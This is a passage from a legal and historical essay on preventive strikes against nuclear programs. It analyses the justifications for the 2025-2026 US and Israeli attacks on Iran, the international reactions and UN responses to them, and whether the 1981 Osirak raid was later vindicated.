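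The Obama administration did not adopt the broadest version of the claim. In a 2016 speech, Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the use of force against imminent attacks. A writer in Just Security thought Egan's position matched a fairly well-established understanding of the law, and knew of no Obama official who had endorsed Bush's wider doctrine.

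## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 and the missing condemnation

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they attacked Iran again and began a much larger war. Both governments openly acknowledged the attacks and wrote to the Security Council to justify them. In 1981 the Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid twelve days after it happened, but it condemned neither attack on Iran. In March 2026 it passed a resolution on the new war that condemned Iran.

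### Two campaigns

The June 2025 campaign centred on Iran's nuclear program. Israel struck first, on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israeli forces bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz, attacked missile sites, and killed commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers hit Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout, and on 23 June it fired 14 at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect the next day. President Donald Trump said that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities.

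The war of 2026 had much wider aims. The United States wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, and to make sure that Iran never had nuclear weapons. In a letter to the General Assembly, the campaign group DAWN (2026) wrote that Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating the nuclear talks, had described a breakthrough the day before the attack. Trump announced the strikes on social media at 2:30 in the morning. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and by mid-March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said more than 15,000 targets had been hit. The June strikes fit the definition of a preventive strike on a weapons program fairly well. The later war had that purpose too, but it also aimed to break Iran's armed forces.

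Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and several Arab countries, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, but the talks that followed failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports from 13 April to 18 June. Fighting resumed on 8 July. PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, reported in *Iran formally notifies UN Security Council of fresh US violations* (2026) that Iran had told the Council of new "large-scale US military attacks". Three days later Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks, according to Holland and Alashray's *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026).

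A second American blockade began on 14 July. A new truce in August again settled nothing, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported that negotiators in New York were exploring a deal in late September in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift the blockade. On 13 November Iran's UN ambassador was still demanding an end to the war and the blockade, according to PressTV's *Iran tells UN Security Council to stop reversing roles* (2026).

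### Four letters to the Security Council

Israel and the United States both wrote to the Security Council after each attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that a state using force under Article 51 bears the burden of justifying it, so these letters are the natural place to look for the legal case.

| Letter | Days after that state's first strikes | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 17 June 2025 | 4 | Defence of its security against Iran's nuclear program and proxies |
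| United States, 27 June 2025 | 5 | Collective self-defence of Israel |
| United States, 10 March 2026 | 10 | Its own self-defence and Israel's, in an "ongoing international armed conflict" |
| Israel, 10 March 2026 | 10 | An armed conflict with Iran that had been going on for years |

Lawyers disagree about what Israel claimed in its June letter. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) treats the letter as a claim of anticipatory self-defence, while an article in Just Security points out that Israel did not expressly invoke self-defence or mention Article 51. In 1981, by contrast, Blum told the Council which right Israel was relying on and why that right should be wider.

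The American justification changed during the war. In its March letter, the United States called its attacks "necessary and proportionate" self-defence, accused Iran of "an unprovoked religious war of annihilation" against Israel, and wrote that any judgment of the threat's imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian misconduct (summarised in McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). On 21 April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer memorandum, in which he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" (reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*). The statement came days before a legal deadline for Trump to get Congress's approval for the war (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over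 decades*).

Supporters of the strikes have therefore made three separate claims: that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat, that the United States was defending Israel, and that the attacks continued a war already under way. Each claim depends on different facts, and combining them can make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

### Was a nuclear attack imminent?

Charles Dunlap, a retired American air force general and military lawyer, made the fullest case for imminence in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He argued that most authorities no longer judge imminence by time alone. In 2016 the Obama administration listed other factors, including how likely an attack was, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender would have a better chance to stop it later. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the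 law on cyber operations, also rejected a strict test of time. Some of them asked whether a state that waited would be unable to defend itself once the attack began.

Dunlap then applied these factors to Iran. By June 2025 Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within days. Its leaders had spent decades calling for Israel's destruction. It had expelled the inspectors after the June strikes and had lost more than 70 air defence and radar units. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that in a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it. If those weapons would soon protect Iran while it built a bomb, early 2026 might have been the last good time to act.

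Israel had a stronger case for striking Iran than it had for striking Iraq in 1981, because Iran had already enriched uranium to a level that few civilian users need and had fired missiles directly at Israel in 2024.

But even the test in the *Tallinn Manual* concerns an expected attack. Marko Milanovic argued on the day of Israel's first strikes in June 2025 that a state could claim anticipatory self-defence only if its enemy had committed itself to attacking. There was no public evidence that Iran, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon, had decided to attack Israel with one. Weller's test is at least as strict. Iran's large stocks of enriched uranium prove that it was dangerous, but they do not show that it had decided to attack, which is the main element of a self-defence claim under either test.

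Rubio's warning has the same weakness as the argument about the unfuelled reactor in the hypothetical case of countries A and B. He described when Iran would become hard to attack but said little about when it would attack anyone. Rubinstein tried to address this in a footnote. He wrote that the last effective chance to protect civilians from "the Islamic Republic or other rogue regime" would come before it had a nuclear weapon, and that a rule requiring a state to wait longer would make self-defence futile. Although he may be right about the military problem, his legal argument repeats Blum's from 1981 and would permit attacks on a state that had never decided to use a bomb.

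The factual case for a strike was weaker in February 2026 than in June 2025. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, collected the evidence in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now". Members of Congress who had seen the intelligence said it showed no imminent threat, and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote the same in his resignation letter on 17 March. Trump had said for months that the nuclear program no longer existed.

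Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the general objection in a newspaper article that November that future risks alone do not give a state grounds for self-defence, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

### Defending an ally

A state may use force to defend another state that is exercising its right of self-defence and asks for help. The United States said that Israel had asked, and nobody seriously disputes that. But if Israel was not lawfully defending itself, the United States could not lawfully help it.

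By 22 June 2025 Iranian missiles had been falling on Israel for more than a week, but Iran fired them after Israel bombed it on 13 June. If a state could strike first, treat the enemy's response as an armed attack and call on its allies for help, the ban on force would hardly restrain any state with allies. The American claim therefore depends on what Iran had done before 13 June.

Finucane (2025), in *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, objected that the United States had not identified any Iranian attack that gave Israel a right to use force. Rubinstein's later memorandum cited Hamas's massacre of 7 October 2023 and the missiles and drones that Iran launched at Israel in April and October 2024. Finucane answered in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) that the April barrage followed an Israeli strike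 that killed Iranian officials in a government building in Damascus, and that the October barrage followed the killings of a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. As for 7 October, Iran had armed and funded Hamas, but the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that supplying weapons to a group is not an armed attack. A state has to send the fighters itself or be substantially involved in what they do.

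Dunlap has two fairly good replies. First, the United States has never accepted the Court's distinction between illegal force and an armed attack, and holds that any illegal force can trigger self-defence. Second, several states, including Iran, have relied on a doctrine called accumulation of events, under which many small attacks can add up to one large one. Iranian-backed militias attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria well over a hundred times between 2021 and 2024. On that view, Iran's record in the region was one long attack on both Israel and the United States.

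This argument accounts for Iran's past attacks better than it justifies the timing of the response. Rubinstein named no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the ceasefire of June 2025 and 28 February 2026. Self-defence is supposed to stop an attack, and a state that responds to old attacks after eight months without a new one is closer to retaliating, which international law forbids.

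### A war that never ended

The claim of an ongoing war was meant to solve the problem of those eight months. Rubinstein's argument has four steps.

1. Iran and its proxies had been attacking Israel and the United States for years, so by 2024 at the latest an armed conflict existed.
2. An armed conflict ends when the parties decide to stop and do stop, or when military operations have closed so completely that more fighting is unlikely.
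3. In June 2025 the parties only paused to negotiate, and all of them kept preparing to fight.
4. The February attack therefore resumed an existing war. The United States did not have to show a new armed attack, an imminent one, or that force was again necessary and proportionate.

Dinstein had defended the Osirak raid as part of an ongoing conflict, but Israel did not adopt that argument. It had become more respectable by June 2025, when the Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany described an ongoing conflict as "more factually and legally viable" than anticipatory or preventive self-defence, according to Just Security's *Iran-Israel-U.S. Conflict Syllabus Supplement*. The facts also supported the argument better than they had for Osirak. Iraq and Israel had last fought eight years before that raid, whereas Iran and Israel had exchanged fire twice in 2024. The American scholars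 Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie argued that once a state has a right of self-defence, it may keep fighting until the enemy can no longer attack or no longer wants to, without justifying each operation separately. Most people think about ordinary wars this way, and nobody expected Britain in 1944 to prove before each raid that a German attack was imminent.

The argument depends on treating the ceasefire of June 2025 as a lull, but the American government had said the war was over. Finucane quotes Trump declaring the "Official END" of the war that month, and Hegseth calling the strikes a success that had produced a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war". In October 2025 the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that it said Trump had ended. Rubinstein, however, wrote that the parties had made no unilateral declarations that hostilities were over.

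More fundamentally, Finucane objects that Rubinstein confused two bodies of law. One governs how armies must behave during a conflict and applies from the first shot, so that prisoners and civilians are protected as early as possible. The other governs whether a state may use force at all. Under the first, capturing a single soldier may be enough to start an armed conflict. If it also removed the limits on going to war, a government could bomb a neighbour's capital because of one prisoner. Finucane also observes that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and that nobody outside Moscow thinks this made the 2022 invasion lawful.

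Rubinstein relied heavily on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, who held the same post under Obama. Egan had said that once a state has "lawfully resorted to force" against an armed group, it need not reassess imminence before every action. Rubinstein extended this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality. A bigger problem is that Egan's rule applies only if the state's first use of force was lawful. An ongoing war can justify new strikes only by the side that was defending itself when the war began. Otherwise Iran could also have resumed hostilities whenever it liked, for instance by bombing an American base in January 2026. The case therefore still depends on who attacked whom first, which brings back the dispute about Damascus, Hamas and the militias.

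The claim that the war had been going on since June 2025 also creates a problem under American law. A president has 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised, and that period would have run out long before February 2026.

This theory matters for the law on prevention because a government that says it is continuing an old war does not have to claim any right to strike a weapons program early. Rubinstein put his argument for prevention in a footnote and in some remarks on how to judge imminence, and wrote that the American case did not depend on it.

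### How governments reacted

Most governments took no clear side on the American and Israeli attack in 2026. Among those that did, more opposed it than supported it. The table sorts some of the more informative reactions by what each government said or did.

| Reaction | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Called the attack illegal | Russia and China; Saudi Arabia, of Israel's strikes; France, of the American strikes | Russia; Spain, which restricted military cooperation |
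| Supported it | Australia; Germany, whose chancellor said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for others | Canada and Australia |
| Urged restraint or stability without judging legality | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, France and Germany, in a joint statement |

Supporters of the strikes worded their statements carefully. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney as backing the United States "in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used almost the same phrase. Both approved of the purpose, and neither sentence mentions self-defence, an armed attack or the UN Charter. The G7 leaders came closer to a legal claim in June 2025, when they affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, but they did not say that this right covered the bombing of Natanz. One of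 them, French President Emmanuel Macron, said a week later that the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim.

Britain's public response had changed greatly since 1981, when its ambassador gave the Council legal reasons for condemning Israel. In June 2025 Britain said that the United States had taken action "to alleviate that threat", and that British forces had not taken part. In February 2026 it said with France and Germany, "We did not participate in these strikes". Britain would have had less reason to keep repeating this if it had thought the strikes lawful. Finucane reports that Britain at first limited its military cooperation with the United States, as Spain did, to avoid complicity in an illegal war. This conduct suggests that British ministers thought the strikes were unlawful but preferred not to say so.

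Some governments did condemn the strikes outright, including some that were not Iran's friends. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, declared that the previous month's attacks had violated international law and the UN Charter, though they did not name Israel or the United States. In 2026 President Vladimir Putin called the new operation "a cynical violation of all norms of human morality and international law". Because Putin had himself ordered the invasion of Ukraine, his statement is very weak evidence of what Russia thinks the law requires. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also said that the air strikes had violated the Charter.

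Public opinion was less divided. Polls in some thirty countries found majorities against the 2026 war nearly everywhere, with Israel as the exception. In a University of Maryland poll that July, 39 per cent of Americans thought the United States and Israel had started the war illegally under international law, and 19 per cent thought they had acted legally. Over 40 per cent took neither view, probably because many people do not closely follow Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence.

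### What the UN bodies did

In June 2025 the Security Council held emergency meetings on the strikes but made no decision. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire, but a ceasefire took effect before any vote. The General Assembly passed no resolution on the strikes either.

The contrast with 1981 is sharpest at the IAEA, whose Board condemned Israel five days after the Osirak strike but condemned nobody at its special sessions in June 2025. That September, Iran, Russia, China and others submitted a draft resolution to the agency's General Conference to prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities, but Iran withdrew it just before the vote, after strong American lobbying. In November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium. Before the bombing, the Board had found that Iran's lack of cooperation raised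 questions "within the competence of the United Nations Security Council", but this finding did not authorize any member to act alone.

On 11 March 2026 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain proposed it on behalf of the Gulf states, and 135 countries co-sponsored it, more than for any earlier Council resolution. The Council condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, and found that they broke international law. It deplored Iran's attacks on airports, energy installations and other civilian targets, demanded that Iran stop, and affirmed the right of self-defence against these attacks. It also condemned Iran's interference with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

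The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli strikes that started the war. China and Russia gave this omission as a reason for abstaining, and Russia's own draft resolution failed.

The resolution's 135 co-sponsors did not necessarily support the war. A government can believe that the United States attacked Iran illegally and also that Iran had no right to fire missiles at an airport in Kuwait. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) takes both positions. An article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly describes Iranian counterattacks as "mere punitive reprisals", because Iran could not reasonably expect them to make it safer. Pakistan voted for the resolution even though it had co-written the ceasefire draft on Iran's behalf the year before.

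Iran insisted that all its actions were defensive, as PressTV's *At UN, Iran defends retaliation, urges Security Council to end US aggression* (2026) reports. It argued that it was hitting American bases, and that countries which let their territory be used against it were legitimate targets. This argument has some force for a base from which aircraft are taking off to bomb Iran, but none for a hotel or a desalination plant. The Gulf states also denied taking any part in the attack.

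The resolution's omission of the strikes still matters. In 1981 the Council had to judge the first strike because there was nothing else to judge, but in 2026 it could judge the response without judging the strikes that prompted it. The United States, which could have vetoed any text that blamed it, voted in favour. The sponsors had a practical reason to leave the strikes out, since including them would have defeated the resolution. The failure of Russia's draft does not show how Council members judged the strikes, because governments withhold votes from a Russian text for many reasons, few of which concern the law on prevention.

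### Why was there no condemnation?

The Council was silent about the strikes because of the American veto. Unlike in 1981, the United States was one of the attackers and would have been voting on its own conduct. But no country could veto the statements that Britain, Germany and Canada made on their own, so the veto does not explain why they also avoided the subject.

Fear of the United States probably explains more of the missing condemnation. Just Security's survey of reactions notes that Trump had answered opposition with tariffs, territorial threats and the abduction of a foreign leader, and that European countries depended on American weapons while Russia threatened them. If fear was decisive, the governments that need the United States least should have spoken most freely. They roughly did, but they include America's rivals, who would have objected anyway. Spain is a more useful case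 because it belongs to NATO and had plenty to lose, yet still refused to help.

Hostility to Iran clearly played a part as well. In September 2025, three months after the bombing, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to delay the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Western governments resented Iran's drones in Ukraine, and Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. The Gulf states' responses come close to a test of this explanation, because the law and the attackers, Israel and the United States, were the same in 2025 and 2026. Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's attack in June 2025, when Iran had not attacked Saudi territory. In March 2026, when Iranian missiles were landing there, it was among the countries asking the Council to condemn Iran.

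Real approval should have led governments to defend the strikes legally and give practical help, but few did either. Apart from the attackers, no government in the table offered a legal defence of the strikes, and European leaders refused to join the war when Trump asked them to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

It is harder to test whether governments now regard the ban on force itself as weaker. In the week of the February attack, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion, so they evidently still believed the ban applied to Russia. But a government might condemn Russia's attempt to conquer its neighbour while tolerating strikes on nuclear plants.

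Three kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- A vote in the General Assembly on a text that condemned the strikes themselves, without mentioning Iran's conduct, would remove the veto and much of the hostility to Iran from the result. It would not remove the fear.
- If a rival of the West openly bombed a neighbour's reactor and gave the same reasons, Western governments would have to apply their view of the law to someone they did not fear offending. The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 is a poor substitute, because Venezuela's government had few Western friends either.
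- Internal legal advice would show what governments believed when they kept quiet. Britain's attorney general, Lord Hermer, reportedly warned ministers in June 2025 against joining the strikes on Iran. If the advice elsewhere was similar, the silence was political, and it would count for very little as *opinio juris*.

### Is the ban on preventive force eroding?

Shany and Cohen gave the Western reaction more weight when they returned to the subject in March 2026. According to their critics in Just Security, they accepted that Iran's threat to Israel did not meet the existing test of an actual or imminent attack, but argued that the mild response reflected a real dissatisfaction with the law. They said the UN had failed for decades to stop Iran from threatening to destroy another member state and arming groups that attacked it. They accused lawyers who condemned Israel and the United States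 without proposing another way to deal with Iran's conduct of "grandstanding". If many governments quietly agreed, they argued, the law might develop a new right of self-preservation, or governments might start to treat some illegal attacks as legitimate. They called the possible new right "highly problematic", but thought international law had to adapt if states were to go on respecting it.

They are right about the danger to a state that fears an attack. The rule forbids it to act, and the Security Council, which is supposed to enforce the rule, cannot act either, so the state can only hope that no attack comes.

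The critics answered that people who break a law to improve it normally say what the new law should be. The United States and Israel did not propose a rule that other countries could use against them. They did not ask the Security Council for authority, where the critics think a request would have failed to get nine votes even without a veto, and they did not try the General Assembly. Trump said he did not need international law and that only his "own morality" limited him. The critics also doubted that silent allies had reached any legal conclusion, because some were afraid of Washington and others liked the prospect of a weaker Iran.

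The critics are right on the narrow question of customary law, because the International Court of Justice's 1986 test requires a state to claim a new right. The United States relied on the existing rights of self-defence and defence of an ally, and its legal adviser expressly declined to rely on imminence. Finucane adds that the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as its legal position, and quotes an American statement about Osirak that the mere "military capacity to injure" another state does not justify force. The Bush doctrine is somewhat at odds with that history.

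The attack is also hard to defend as illegal but legitimate. Dunlap suggested that Iran's massacre of protesters might be one of the rare cases, like Kosovo, that excuse an intervention without the Security Council's permission. An activist he cites put the dead at 20,000 to 30,000. But neither attacker gave stopping the killings as its legal justification, and a campaign against missiles, ships and nuclear sites was poorly suited to protecting demonstrators. The polls and the refusals to help also suggest that most governments and publics did not see the attack as legitimate.

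The ban may be weakening in a way that this debate largely misses. If other governments accept that an unfinished conflict removes the need for a new justification, any two enemies that have exchanged fire and not made a stable peace can attack each other's weapons programs without mentioning prevention. India, for example, said in May 2025 that it had only paused its military operation against Pakistan, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Finucane warned that such a permissive justification could further erode the limits on force. The imminence requirement would formally remain, but governments could avoid it in the disputes where they are most tempted to strike.

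## Whether later results can justify a strike

The United States voted to condemn the Osirak raid in 1981, but several of its leaders later praised it. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm", the war that had just driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects this and similar tributes. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* quotes President Bill Clinton calling the raid, in retrospect, "a really good thing". Such remarks suggest that a strike other governments condemned can become legitimate once events prove the attacker right.

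A preventive strike can be called "right" in three senses. The threat was real if the target state was building a weapon or had decided to build one. The strike worked if it ended the program or at least, on balance, delayed it. The attackers judged well if their decision was reasonable on the evidence they had, whatever happened later. A government can pass one of these tests and fail another, for instance if it bombs a real weapons plant but this leads the target state to build more plants underground.

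### What the discovery of 1991 proved

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program. Ruys notes that some scholars thought this vindicated Israel. Louis René Beres and Yoash Tsiddon-Chatto called the raid "heroic and indispensable", and wrote that without it Saddam Hussein's forces might have had atomic warheads in 1991.

The discovery proves that Iraq was seeking a bomb in the late 1980s. It is much weaker evidence about 1981, because most of what the inspectors found was built after the raid. There is some evidence of earlier intentions. In September 1975 Saddam called the purchase of the French reactors "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But Saddam also imprisoned Jafar Dhia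 Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979, and was still holding him when Israel attacked, which suggests that Iraq was not in a hurry to get a bomb.

The most detailed research is by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed scientists from the program and used Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion. She concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist". She described the effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". In her view, Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if the country later acquired a more suitable reactor out of the inspectors' sight.

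Iraqi scientists had a motive to tell the story this way, since it makes their bomb program look like a response to Israeli aggression. Jafar's memoir also dates the quest for weapons to the raid, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Reiter thinks a similar claim by another scientist, Imad Khadduri, is probably an overstatement. The CIA judged in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the raid had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions, which implies that Iraq already had some. The fairest reading is that Iraq wanted the option of a bomb in 1981 but had no organised program to make one.

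Osirak would also have been a poor source of plutonium. Reiter gathered estimates of how much it could have produced each year if Iraq had somehow evaded inspection. Even a very advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or 10 kg with uranium packed around the core |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg |
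| France | About 4 kg |
| Israel | About 8 kg |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg |

The Iraqis themselves estimated that one bomb would have taken at least two and a half years. To divert enough plutonium, they would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, near French technicians who filed daily reports. The extra fuel consumption would also have alerted France, which could have stopped supplying the reactor.

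### Iraq's program after the raid

Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and put him to work on a secret weapons program, which he eventually ran. Reiter, drawing on Jafar and Hamza, reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

These figures may be too high. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and the former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think that Hamza exaggerated. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. All the accounts describe a large expansion, but the raid did not necessarily cause all of it. Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the decade and had other reasons to want a bomb.

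Iraq also became better at hiding its work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the scientists worked elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), the US State Department's intelligence branch warned in a classified assessment that the raid might have done more harm than good.

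Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Tamsett argued that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which posed problems it could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that this route was harder and slower, so she calls the raid's effects mixed. But she concludes that the most important effect was the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts (quoted in Carpenter and Grufman, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, 2011).

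Reiter doubts that the switch set Iraq back much, because inspectors and the French would have stopped it from making plutonium at Osirak anyway. By 1991 Iraqi engineers also had not mastered several parts that any nuclear bomb needs, such as the explosive lenses that compress its core. If Reiter is right, Iraq would not have had a bomb during the Gulf War even if Israel had left the reactor alone, so the strike did not provide the benefit for which Cheney thanked the pilots.

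Iraq was nevertheless making progress. It had one working centrifuge by August 1990, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995. It never got that far because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, cites the raid as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success makes a country less safe in the long run.

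Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence during the Al-Kibar strike, defends both operations in *The Begin Doctrine*, published in 2018 by the Israeli research institute INSS. He argues that they delayed Iraq and Syria far longer than any engineer would have predicted, because later events diverted both governments from rebuilding. This is a reasonable defence of striking to delay a program, since a delay leaves time for other events to intervene. It is stronger for Syria, which as far as anyone knows did not secretly build a larger program, than for Iraq, which used some of the time for a more determined effort. Yadlin also describes the strikes as free of casualties, although by Fields's count the Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

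### Did Israel judge well on what it knew?

Israel's leaders had good reason in 1981 to think that Saddam wanted a bomb, but less reason to think that Osirak would give him one undetected, since they knew about the inspections and the French technicians. They also made incorrect claims to the Security Council, such as the one about a hidden laboratory.

Israeli leaders could have foreseen that the raid might backfire. Yadlin lists the main arguments against bombing a reactor, including that it delays a determined government by only a few years and may speed up that government's efforts. He says Israeli leaders debated the pros and cons thoroughly before both strikes. They presumably thought a few years' delay was worth the risk. That judgment is defensible, but they expressed far more certainty in public.

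Al-Kibar is the clearest example of how a good result can differ from a good decision. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, later captured the area around the reactor, and Yadlin argues that it might have obtained fissile material if Israel had not bombed the site. Many people find this the best argument for the strike, but nobody in Israel's government could have predicted in 2007 what the group would conquer, so its conquests have no bearing on whether the government decided well. President Bush's refusal to bomb the same reactor without proof of a weapons program was also reasonable on the evidence, even if the world is better off because Israel went ahead.

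### Comparing other attacks

One or two raids cannot show what such strikes usually achieve. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have nuclear weapons. It tests statistically which conditions made states more likely to attack or consider attacking, but does not measure whether the attacks worked.

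They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In the version published in 2010, a history of violent conflict between the two states was strongly linked to attacks, with an estimate of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, reports that other researchers reproduced these numbers with the original data and code. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The entry does not report whether other statistical methods give the same result.

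The finding about condemnation is less certain than it sounds, because researchers can count only the plans that later became public. If a government dropped the idea of a strike at once for fear of condemnation, the data would not distinguish it from one that never felt threatened. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives two examples of governments that did worry about condemnation. India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". Bush wrote that bombing Al-Kibar without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

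There is modest evidence that strikes set back weapons programs. Of sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime delayed the target's program somewhat, while those in wartime often missed or suffered from poor intelligence. Fuhrmann writes that in the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear sites, and some facilities survived partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

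Feared nuclear programs do not always lead to disaster, even when nobody bombs them. The United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa's in the 1970s and unsuccessfully asked the United States for help. South Africa built several bombs and later gave them up. But if Fuhrmann and Kreps are right that governments bomb the programs that frighten them most, the spared countries may have been less dangerous from the start, which makes their later behaviour a poor guide to what Saddam would have done with a bomb.

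### Iran's missing uranium

Before the June 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors could measure Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By mid-September, Opinio Juris reported, the agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440.9 kilograms of it because Iran had blocked inspections at the main sites. Iran and the agency had just announced a tentative deal on access, but it was conditional and vague. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, as roughly enough for one bomb. By that measure, Iran's stock could have supplied about ten bombs if enriched further.

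The strikes seriously damaged buildings and equipment, but according to early American intelligence assessments, they set the program back only months. The missing uranium may matter more than the length of the delay, because a few hundred kilograms of it is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. An attacker that destroys the plant but loses track of the uranium may know less about the remaining danger than it did before the strike.

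The threat from Iran was more real than the threat from Iraq in 1981, because inspectors had documented Iran's enriched uranium. There was still no public evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The attackers themselves did not think the strikes had removed the threat, since they attacked again eight months later, partly for the same reason.

It is harder to say whether Israel and the United States judged well, but they had been warned of the risk. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 International Security policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that strikes may discourage countries with very little nuclear technology and have mixed effects on more advanced ones. Countries that can already produce their own fissile material, such as Iran, might speed up their efforts. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and Carpenter and Grufman report that she warned against using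 Iraq's case to predict others.

Iran did not visibly rush to a bomb after June 2025, and even Rubio said the following February that it was not enriching. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, although inspectors were not there to confirm what Iran was doing in secret. The second war then made it impossible to know what the June strikes would have achieved by themselves. The Gulf War similarly interrupted Iraq's program.

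### Why governments cannot wait for the result

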